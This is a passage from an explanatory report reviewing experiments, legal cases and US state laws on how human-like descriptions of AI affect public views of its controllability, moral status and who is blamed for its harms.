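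Even the 0.12 may not come from wording alone. Hou and colleagues tried to keep the content the same, but the human-like packet describes understanding language models as a step towards "controlling future models", while the neutral one describes it as a step towards "improving the reliability of future models". In the human-like version, a team works to stop a superintelligence "from going rogue". In the neutral version, the team researches ways to ensure predictable and reliable outcomes. These edits remove a danger as well as a human-like description, which might well make readers worry less about control.

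The comprehension test may also have biased the groups. Each of the four main packets started with 200 readers. The researchers lost 38 from the neutral packet on language models and 25 from the human-like one, but only 9 and 10 from those on recommendation systems. Among the people who remained, those with the neutral language-model packet had rated AI's effect on society lower before they read anything (1.84 against 2.20). Hou and colleagues compared changes in answers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people who start with different views may also respond differently.

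### "Neural network" in both versions

The experiment did not test brain metaphors. Both versions of the language-model packet explain that these models are neural networks, and one comprehension question is about which kind of neural network they use. Both versions of the recommendation packet mention graph neural networks. The word "brain" appears only in the danger packet, in a remark about why some people come to desire money for its own sake.

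Both groups read the term "neural network", so if it made readers think of a brain, comparing the groups would not show the effect. The experiment provides evidence about verbs such as "think" and about sentences that present AI as acting by itself. To test the brain metaphor, researchers could use the same articles and questions but write "neural network" in one version, "digital brain" in another and "layered statistical model" in a third.

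### One reading and many

Participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task and answered the second set of questions right after reading. About 89% had used a chatbot, and 74% interacted with AI systems at least occasionally, so one more article that calls a model thoughtful may add little to what such people already believe.

Outside an experiment, people encounter human-like language repeatedly, and often only in headlines. According to lecture slides from Stanford, news headlines score even higher on AnthroScore than the scientific papers they report on. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might build up over time and that small effects could matter across millions of people. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations, far too small for their experiment to detect reliably, would raise the share of a population on one side of a question from 50% to about 54%.

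But repetition could also weaken the effect, since readers may stop noticing a familiar figure of speech. The rise in human-like metaphors that Cheng and colleagues recorded among Americans in 2023 and 2024 doesn't show whether repetition strengthens or weakens the effect, because people were also using chatbots more. To separate the effect of wording from that of chatbot use, researchers would have to control the wording people see over weeks or months, for example by randomly assigning newsletter subscribers to one of two versions.

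### Trust in products and chatbots

Researchers have also tested more than once whether wording affects trust, which is a different belief from controllability. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advice systems or two AI tutors, and wrote a human-like and a neutral pitch of under 80 words for each product. For each pair, 954 people read the human-like pitch for one product and the neutral pitch for the other, then chose which they would trust more or which would give better output. Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like pitch. Two of the researchers, Nanna Inie and Emily Bender, are critics of human-like language about AI, so they had little reason to hope for this result.

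The study also comes closer than Hou and colleagues' to testing the effect of brain words. Inie and colleagues divided human-like language into four categories. One, biological metaphors, covers neural nets, neurons and synapses, and the others present a system as thinking, acting or communicating. The overall result averages all four categories, so it does not isolate the effect of "neuron". The researchers also tied each category to particular products. They used biological metaphors for legal advice and online health diagnosis in the first round and for vehicles and drones in the second, so a difference between categories could come from the products.

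One result suggested that the kind of wording matters. In the first round, 111 people chose a recommendation system called IntelliTrade as the one they would trust for themselves, and 71 of them had seen the version that described it as a thinker. Inie and colleagues rotated the categories between products in the second round to avoid reading too much into results like this.

In Germany, machine-like wording had a clearer effect than human-like wording. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 people a news-style article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Half read a version that stressed risks, and half read one that stressed progress. The article described the chatbot in human-like terms (warm and empathetic), machine-like terms (precise and objective), or neither.

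In the article about risks, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the plain text. The human-like description raised it by 0.28, but this gain was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. In the article about progress, the machine-like description did not raise trust. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that signs of precision reassured people who had just read about risks but were redundant for those who had read good news.

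Many participants seem to have answered carelessly, which is one reason for caution about the results. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block, but that would have removed 73.5% of the sample. They relaxed the rule before analysing the data.

Still, the German experiment includes a plain text with neither human-like nor machine-like descriptions, and Hou and colleagues' experiment does not. Hou and colleagues' neutral packets are full of algorithms, computation and statistical patterns, so they resemble the German machine-like version more than the plain one. In the German article about risks, both kinds of description raised trust above the plain text, but they differed from each other by only 0.20 points. An experiment that compares only human-like with machine-like wording could therefore find almost no difference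 even if both kinds of wording change what readers think.

### Telling people that AI has no awareness

Advocates who want to calm fears about AI could go beyond avoiding human-like verbs and deny outright that AI is conscious, as the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends. The institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, wants to turn public attention from AI takeover to bias in AI systems.

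The researchers first tested five definitions of AI on 250 people, who rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one definition. People understood AI better afterwards whichever definition they read, and 21% felt that their understanding had changed. Two definitions worked best at drawing attention away from the idea that AI is sentient. One, the simplest of the five, called AI a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. The other stated that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". The pilot had no control group without a definition, so part of the improvement in understanding may come from answering the same questions twice.

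The institute then surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023, comparing people who read a short message with people who read none. Two of the messages denied that AI is aware and also described the people who choose data, design systems and interpret results. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans was 4.4% lower after one message and 6.2% lower after the other, and one of these differences was only marginally significant. The effect is modest and concerns a belief closely related to whether AI can be controlled, but it could come from the description of human work rather than the denial of awareness.

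The evidence that the denial itself affects beliefs about control comes from focus groups and interviews by FrameWorks Institute. People who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness, and they began to talk about it as a technology that humans can control. The focus groups had only 36 participants, and the interviews had no comparison group. Most of the survey answers also date from before or just after the release of ChatGPT, so people who now use chatbots daily may be harder to persuade.

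The institute warns that the denial might make AI seem objective and free of error, because a machine without awareness lacks human failings. It therefore advises advocates who use the denial to also explain how people shape AI and how data can be biased. The German experiment gives the warning some support, since describing a chatbot as precise and objective increased trust in it.

A sentence denying that AI is aware also adds a claim, so any change in people's answers is a response to new information and not strictly a framing effect. That claim does not justify worrying less about losing control of AI. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about fast learning machines, for example, did not require them to be conscious.

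## Describing AI as sentient: experiments and laws on moral status

The claim that an AI system has feelings made headlines in June 2022, when the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could have good and bad experiences such as pleasure and pain. Since then, researchers have tested how descriptions of sentience affect moral concern for AI, and several American states have passed laws denying AI personhood. All of this evidence concerns human-like language except a survey question about digital copies of human brains.

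### The LaMDA episode

Lemoine's job was to check whether LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory text. He published an edited conversation with the model in which its answers described a fear of being switched off. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him the following month. A spokesperson said that the company's ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them.

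Outside experts mostly dismissed the idea that LaMDA was sentient. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts" and argued that such models only match patterns in text. According to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, scientists and philosophers generally would not agree that LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA's answers were weak evidence of sentience because a model trained on human writing can produce sentences about the fear of death whether or not it feels anything.

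The Post's article also used a brain metaphor, describing neural networks as an architecture that mimics the human brain. Emily Bender objected in the same article that terms such as "learning" and "neural nets" create a false analogy with the brain. In the published conversation, Lemoine told LaMDA that it was largely a neural network with millions of neurons, some of which might correspond to feelings. But he had based his belief that LaMDA was sentient mainly on what the model wrote, so the word "neuron" probably did not prompt that belief.

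### Public belief before and after

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs a survey of public opinion called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report on one wave from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 participants in total. In 2023, Americans attributed more mind to AI and felt more moral concern for it than in 2021. That year, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 38% supported legal rights for them.

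The LaMDA story and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 both fell between these waves. The survey had no wave in the five months between them, so it can't show how much of the change, if any, came from Lemoine's claim.

Americans also felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021. In 2021, 51% thought that AI might harm them personally and 65% that it might harm future generations. These questions asked about "robots/AIs" in general, so they do not show whether people fear sentient systems more than others. People also attributed less mind to large language models than to "robots/AIs", possibly because "robot" reminds them of science fiction characters, while a language model is a program that many people have used.

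The newest published survey wave dates from November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults believed that sentient AIs already existed, 45% did not and 38% were unsure. Among people with an opinion, support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025 but gives no results from it.

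### The Corion experiments

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, used an invented "smart artificial assistant" called Corion to separate the effect of a description from everything else people have heard about AI, which a survey can't do. They wanted to distinguish autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), which stories about AI tend to combine.

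In three pilot studies with 374 people, researchers asked what "autonomy" and "sentience" meant to the public and tested draft descriptions. Participants connected autonomy with independence and decision-making, and sentience with feeling, awareness and consciousness. They listed free will under both, so the two ideas overlap in ordinary use.

The four main experiments had 2,702 participants, all American adults recruited through Prolific. Everyone read that an AI called Corion does calculations, solves problems and summarises information. Some then read seven statements and an example presenting Corion as autonomous. In the example, a breeze cools the room, and Corion switches on unprompted and decides to read about wind instead of doing calculations. In the description of a sentient Corion, the breeze gives it intense pleasure. Matching texts described Corion as not autonomous or not sentient.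 Everyone then read about a working day on which the boss blames Corion for a mistake and makes it work overtime.

Participants rated how much mind Corion had, using questions about thinking and feeling. They also rated statements about AIs in general, including whether AIs deserve respect and may harm people. The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so Corion could have both qualities, either one or neither.

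The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Those for experiments 3 and 4 are conversions from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality described | Mind perception | Moral treatment of AIs | Perceived harm from AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | 1.47 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | 2.14 | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
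| 3 | 741 | Sentience | 2.49 | 0.41 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | 1.97 | 0.28 | 0.06 (not significant) |

The very large effects on mind perception are unsurprising, because participants read that Corion feels pleasure just before answering questions about whether it has feelings. The effects on moral treatment are more informative, because a description of one fictional assistant made people somewhat more willing to say that AIs in general deserve respect and should not be damaged without their consent. A widely read story about one chatbot could plausibly do the same.

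The researchers conclude that sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did. Experiment 3 clearly supports this, but in experiment 4 the two had almost equal effects on moral treatment, and in the first two experiments autonomy had the larger effect. On a second measure, whether fairness applies to AIs, sentience had the larger effect in both combined experiments. Corion received the least moral consideration when it had neither quality, and in the largest experiment it received no more with both than with one.

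Autonomy made AIs seem more harmful in every experiment that varied it, although the effect shrank to 0.11 in the largest. Sentience did so only in experiment 2, where the text did not mention autonomy. Readers seem to have inferred autonomy from sentience, since they rated the sentient Corion 37 points more autonomous on a 100-point scale than the non-sentient one. When the text stated whether Corion was autonomous, sentience raised its perceived autonomy by only about 0.4 standard deviations, down from 1.64, and no longer made it seem more threatening. The researchers suggest this explanation, but note that ChatGPT had also changed the news between the earlier and later experiments.

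This suggests that journalists who report a machine's feelings may also make it sound self-governing unless they address the point. However, the harm questions did not ask whether people could correct or switch off an AI system, so the evidence about controllability is indirect. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans on advanced AI in experiment 2, lowered it in experiment 3 and made no difference in experiment 4, while describing it as autonomous never affected support.

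These are not framing effects in the strict sense, because a Corion that feels pleasure is actually different from one that feels nothing. The texts were also far more forceful than a headline verb such as "thinks". The effect of about 0.3 standard deviations on moral concern is therefore more likely an upper limit on the effect of ordinary news wording than an estimate of it.

Prolific participants are unusual too. In the 2024 AIMS wave, 64% of a Prolific sample had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. The Prolific sample also expressed less moral concern for AI (2.51 against 2.94 on a five-point scale) and felt less threatened by it. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of this gap. Random assignment still makes the Corion comparisons fair, but the effects might be larger or smaller among people who know less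 about AI. The same applies to Hou and colleagues' experiment, which also used Prolific.

### Copies of a human brain

One item in the AIMS survey is the closest any of this research comes to a brain metaphor. Anthis and colleagues asked people how much moral concern they felt for different kinds of AI, and "exact digital copies of human brains" received the most, averaging 3.43 out of 5.

This suggests that a connection with the brain matters to people when they take it literally. But an exact copy of a human brain might have a person's memories and feelings, whereas a newspaper that calls a chatbot a digital brain is only making a comparison. The word "human" in the item could also account for some of the concern.

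A brain metaphor would probably have to suggest feeling, not just intelligence, to have much effect on views of AI's moral status. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 44% of the American public said that having emotions contributes "a great deal" to deserving moral consideration. 33% of the public said the same of perception and awareness, compared with 19% of AI researchers, and 22% of the researchers said these traits contribute nothing. People who call AI a brain may not have emotions in mind. One respondent in Cheng and colleagues' survey, for instance, compared AI to a brain that works without emotions.

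### State laws on personhood and sentience

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. It doesn't depend on sentience, since companies have it and dogs don't. American legislators have nevertheless used both sentience and personhood in bills about AI. Four states have enacted laws that deny AI personhood, and others have considered doing so.

| State | Measure | Status | Content |
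|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 law | Enacted | No personhood for AI, animals, environmental elements or objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 law | Enacted | Similar list, excluded from the definition of "person" |
| Utah | 2024 law | Enacted, with a court challenge | Government bodies may not grant or recognise personhood for AI and ten other categories |
| Tennessee | SB 837 / HB 849 | Enacted April 2026 | "Person" excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines |
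| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Passed the House 94–2 but not enacted | No legal personhood for AI |
| Ohio | HB 469 | In committee | AI is nonsentient and cannot be a person |
| Missouri | HBs 1746 and 1769 | Approved 10–0 in a House committee | AI is nonsentient and cannot be a person |
| Kentucky | Bill announced September 2026 | Proposed | AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability |

The early laws had little to do with AI and were aimed mainly at environmental campaigners. According to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of 11 categories that cannot be granted legal personhood, which includes weather and atmospheric gases as well as AI. The Washington bill followed a vote in the city of Everett to give a river legal rights, and its sponsor, Hunter Abell,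 called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Utah's sponsor reportedly wanted to stop people from "weaponizing" personhood.

Later sponsors had AI in mind, and some cited news stories. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions a company that appointed a robot as its chief executive and a Wyoming candidate who tried to run an AI system for public office. The House passed the bill 93–2, and it became law on 28 April, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

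Cody Maynard, the Republican sponsor of Oklahoma's bill against AI personhood, told reporters that people were trying to marry AI companions and asking whether these systems were sentient. In Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he says that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto AI. His bill was waiting for a Senate vote in April 2026 and went no further, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that he may bring back some of his ideas. The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* reports that the White House intervened against a Missouri state senator's bill that combined a ban on AI personhood with a ban on harmful deepfake videos.

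The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* makes the broadest claims about minds. Under the bill, no AI system could "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings", nor could it marry, own property or serve as a company director. The owner or user would be responsible for any harm, and developers could be liable for design defects. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not reduce anyone's liability.

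The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican who chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee, gave a religious reason for the declaration about sentience. In *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025), he argues that humans bear the image of God and that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. He defended the rule on liability on practical grounds, saying he wanted courts to hold responsible "the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". As evidence that the problem was real, he read reporters a post about a woman in Japan who had married her AI boyfriend.

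Claggett's committee held three hearings in October and November 2025, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page listed no others by June 2026. TechNet, an industry group, told the committee that the liability rules threatened developers' existence. The Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill because a company might otherwise blame its own AI agent for harm. Cory Scott, head of a cybersecurity and privacy centre at Cleveland State University, warned that the definition of AI was broad enough to include spellcheckers. He also wanted the bill to use "consciousness" instead of "sentience", arguing that animals are sentient but nobody treats them as rational decision-makers.

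The Ohio bill contains no brain metaphors, and the words "brain" and "neuron" do not appear in it. It does use human-like language, both in denying AI consciousness and in defining AI as a system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions". The official summary of Missouri's bill, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, has much the same wording. Tennessee's law lists types of machine and does not mention minds. The sponsors' stated reasons show that news about AI reached them, but the stories they cited were about AI in human roles, such as spouse, candidate or chief executive. Nothing in their statements suggests that the wording of those stories, rather than the events they reported, changed their minds.

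### Too much mind or too little

Legislators mostly worry that people will overestimate how much of a mind AI has. Someone who believes that a chatbot loves them may let it influence decisions about money or health, and a company could try to escape liability by claiming that its system acted independently. According to the AIMS figures, about one in six American adults thought in 2024 that sentient AI already existed. Other experiments have tested how much people blame AI systems for harm.

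The opposite mistake would be to deny moral concern to a system that could suffer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found that the median AI researcher gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. The researchers' average estimate of the chance that AI systems capable of suffering existed in 2024 was 5%, and their median estimate was zero.

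Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but he objects that the laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. He notes that Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain", and that its researchers have found emotion-like representations that influence the model's behaviour, though they caution that these do not show whether it feels anything. He also fears that oversight bodies will treat the matter as settled. He compares this risk to the effect of a 1996 US law that barred a federal health agency from using funds to promote gun control. Funding for gun violence research then fell by 96%, even though the law did not forbid such research.

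The comparison is limited, as Rost partly concedes, because the AI bills do not affect research funding. Legislatures can also repeal laws that have no expiry date, so these laws do not settle the question permanently. His essay counts all nine states together, although only the Ohio and Missouri measures clearly deny that AI can be conscious. The Tennessee law assigns no rights to machines and does not address whether they could feel.

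A state can keep people and companies responsible for harm by excluding AI from the definition of a person, as Tennessee did, without declaring anything about consciousness. It could still protect AI systems later if evidence of suffering appeared, just as cruelty laws protect animals that are not legal persons. For states that want to legislate on consciousness, Rost proposes a law that expires after ten years unless legislators renew it, or a review that begins when a body such as the National Academies reports a major change in the science. In Britain, a standing committee similarly advises Parliament on animal sentience as the evidence develops.

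## Experiments and disputes about who is to blame

The sponsors of the Ohio and Oklahoma bills wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI systems for harm. Human-like language might make that excuse more believable. Researchers have tested this by changing how a story describes an AI system and then asking readers who was responsible. None of these experiments was designed to test brain metaphors, and they measure blame rather than legal liability.

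### The case of Dr. A.I.

Grammar can change how much people blame a person. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, some participants read that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and set fire to a tablecloth, while others read that "the candle toppled". Those who read the first version blamed Mrs Smith more and thought she should pay more. A later replication found the same.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether this also works for a machine. In their story, a language model called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people go to hospital, one dies, and the families are preparing to sue the company, Health A.I.

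In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew" about its users, and then "made an error". In the instrument version, it "was designed to provide" good advice based on the company's data, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it. The two versions differ in more than grammar, because the agent version uses the mental verbs "tried" and "knew", and only that version calls the advice an error.

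The researchers recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and excluded 35 who did not finish or badly misremembered the story. That left 57 readers of the agent version and 65 of the instrument version. These students rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, and how much experience they themselves had with AI. Most reported little experience, with a median rating of 10.

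| Average responsibility | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages are almost the same, but Petersen and Almor argue that they are not very informative, because many students gave the AI a rating of exactly 0, 50 or 100. Using a regression designed for such ratings, they found that the effect of the wording depended on experience with AI (p = 0.032). Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the wording made it the agent, and more experienced students did not. The researchers suggest that people without their own idea of how AI works adopt the one the text offers.

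They also concluded that the agent version made students hold the company less responsible, whatever their experience with AI, and warned that such language could help companies escape accountability. On average, though, readers of the agent version held the company slightly more responsible. This kind of contradiction can arise when a regression includes an interaction between wording and experience. The estimated effect of wording then applies to a student at the zero point of the experience scale, who may have almost no experience with AI, rather than to the average student.

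The published figures also fit the conclusion badly. The coefficient for wording is negative and its interaction with experience is positive, which normally means that the effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows, but Petersen and Almor report that it grew stronger.

The sample is also small. By the rule of thumb for the smallest detectable effect, groups of 57 and 65 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.51 standard deviations or more, which is 18 points for the AI and 12 for the company. The 95% confidence interval for the company runs from about 5 points less responsibility in the agent version to 11 points more. Petersen and Almor had no expected effect size to use in planning their sample. They considered it large enough because their estimate of the effect had barely moved over the last 15 participants, but an estimate moves less with each new participant even when it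 is wrong.

Experience with AI mattered far more than wording. The least experienced quarter of students gave the AI an average of 59.6 points, and the most experienced quarter gave it 33.8.

### AI as an artist

In October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold the portrait *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The Parisian art collective Obvious had made it with an image-generating neural network, apparently using code by a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, who received nothing. Christie's announced that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind".

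Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested how such descriptions affect the credit and blame given to the people involved. About 320 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read about an artwork made with AI. One version described the AI as a tool that an artist used, and the other described it as an artist itself. The artwork either succeeded at auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine.

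Describing the AI as an artist raised the responsibility people gave it by about 0.3 standard deviations. The p-value printed for this result, 0.0004, is too small for the test statistic beside it, but the researchers' regression gives 0.007. The description also lowered the human artist's responsibility by almost 0.4 standard deviations and raised that of the technologist, who had written the learning algorithm, by about 0.35. The changes were larger when people divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans. In both versions, people held the human artist most responsible, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd whose pictures had trained the system.

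The researchers found that a human-like AI moved responsibility from the person who used it to the person who built it. They had considered the possibility that it would instead reduce the responsibility of everyone involved. If this finding holds for harm outside art, human-like language might shift blame from a hospital that uses a diagnostic system to the company that developed it. The Dr. A.I. story could not have shown such a shift, because one company both built and released the model.

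Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. In the agent version, the AI also acted more independently, so readers may have responded to what it did as well as to the wording.

### An AI with a name and hobbies

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) went further by giving the AI a personality. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that put high-status staff first in the queue for Covid-19 vaccines, or about one that censored important news. The vaccine AI was described to some participants as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking, owns a dog and loves *Star Wars*. They rated the AI's fault at 3.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 among people who read about an ordinary program. They also blamed the company and the programmers slightly more, but these differences were not statistically significant.

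In the next experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some learned that it was called Tony, played the guitar and "can make intentional decisions". All participants then divided responsibility among five parties. Tony received 10.2%, compared with 5.8% for the unnamed AI, while the company received 23.2% when the AI was Tony and 29.5% when it was unnamed. Joo interprets this as an early sign that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

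The evidence for that is weak. Both differences were significant only in one-sided tests, and Joo had not predicted which of the human parties would benefit. The shares of blame also had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame for Tony had to come from someone else. In the vaccine and news experiment, where people could blame everyone as much as they liked, nobody else's blame fell significantly. Joo notes that the results depend on how researchers measure blame.

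### Why the experiments disagree

In contrast to these studies, the pooled results of Hou and colleagues favoured no effect of wording on whom people hold responsible.

| Experiment | People | Human-like version | Measure of blame | Blame of the AI | Blame of people and companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Almor | 122 | Dr. A.I. "tried" and "knew" | Separate ratings | Same average, higher among inexperienced students | Disputed for the company |
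| Epstein and colleagues | About 320 | AI is the artist | Ratings and division of money | Higher | Lower for the artist, higher for the technologist |
| Joo, vaccines and news | 163 | Name, age and hobbies | Separate ratings | Higher | No significant change |
| Joo, violent videos | 101 | Name, hobby and intentions | Shares of 100% | Higher (one-sided test) | Lower for the company (one-sided test) |
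| Hou and colleagues | 718 | Human-like verbs in background articles | Ranking of three parties | Evidence for no effect | Evidence for no effect |

The most important difference between the studies is where the human-like wording appears. In the first three, it is part of the story of the harm. Hou and colleagues instead changed the wording of articles about how AI works, then gave everyone the same stories to judge. Most of these stories describe a person or organization using an AI system, such as a maths teacher who overlooks errors in course material the system generated. Any effect of the articles had to carry over into a new text that presented AI as a tool.

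The strength of the manipulation also matters. Replacing "thinks" with "processes" is a much smaller change than inventing Tony, a guitar player who makes intentional decisions. Tony's intentions, like Corion's feelings, give readers new information about the system as well as new wording.

The use of rankings is another reason. A ranking changes only when one party passes another, and because Hou and colleagues averaged ranks over six stories, a single swap in one story shifts a party's average by just 0.17. Tony's share of the blame nearly doubled, but a ranking could miss that change entirely because on average he still received less blame than any other party, including the government.

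The experiments also differ in their stakes, though it is less clear that this matters. Hou and colleagues averaged answers about trivial and serious harms, from wrong opening hours to false guidelines in a public health emergency, so an effect limited to serious harms would look smaller in their results. But in the art experiment, the effect on how much responsibility people assigned to the AI did not differ significantly between a success and a fine.

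Together, the experiments suggest that a story can lead readers to blame an AI system more by presenting it as the one who acted. They give much weaker support to the claim that readers then blame its developer less.

### The airline and its chatbot

The best-known legal dispute over blaming an AI system concerns a refund of a few hundred Canadian dollars. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within that period, but got no refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

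In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, accepted all of this and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

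According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers concluded that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. Journalists often report that the airline itself called the chatbot a separate legal entity, but that was Rivers's description of its argument.

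Human-like language played little part in the outcome. Air Canada provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers described chatbots in general as automated systems that respond to a person's input. Describing the chatbot in more human-like terms would not have helped the airline much, since companies are usually liable for what their employees tell customers on their behalf. *Moffatt* is also a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts.

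In June 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a state bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), reproduced a BBC article in which Air Canada "said" that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Those words were the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument, not a quotation. The committee used the case as an example of a company trying to blame its AI, which is still fair because Air Canada did deny responsibility for its chatbot.

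### Laws against blaming the AI

The bill became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Under it, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and that some developers had attempted this defence. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it, so the law is mainly a precaution.

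Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the bill would prevent companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final law partly addresses this concern, because defendants can still argue that their system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. Plaintiffs must also prove their case.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would take a broader approach by treating AI systems as products. People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise. The developer would also be liable if the product was unreasonably dangerous when sold, even if it had taken every possible care. The bill's definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could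 not easily deny responsibility for something nobody intended its model to learn.

The bill would make a company that only uses an AI system liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach. It would also bar developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.

The bill has made little progress. The tracker PolicyRisk shows that two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, joined as cosponsors in March 2026. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025 as the latest action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

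The European Union has already changed its rules with the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. In deciding whether a product is defective, they also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.

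The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A European patient harmed by a real Dr. A.I. could claim under it, but a passenger in Moffatt's position would need another legal ground.

None of these rules lets a company avoid liability simply by saying that the AI acted on its own, but a company may still argue that nobody could have known what the system would do. California allows evidence about foreseeability. Under the AI LEAD Act, a claim over inadequate warnings would depend on whether the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. In Europe, a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

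In court, a brain metaphor could matter most when jurors decide what the developer should have foreseen. A juror who thinks of the system as a digital brain with ideas of its own might find its behaviour unforeseeable and excuse the developer. Another might reason that a company should never have released a brain it could not predict. The experiments don't settle which reaction is more common, because researchers asked participants how responsible each party was, not what the developer should have foreseen.

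### The case for changing the language of laws

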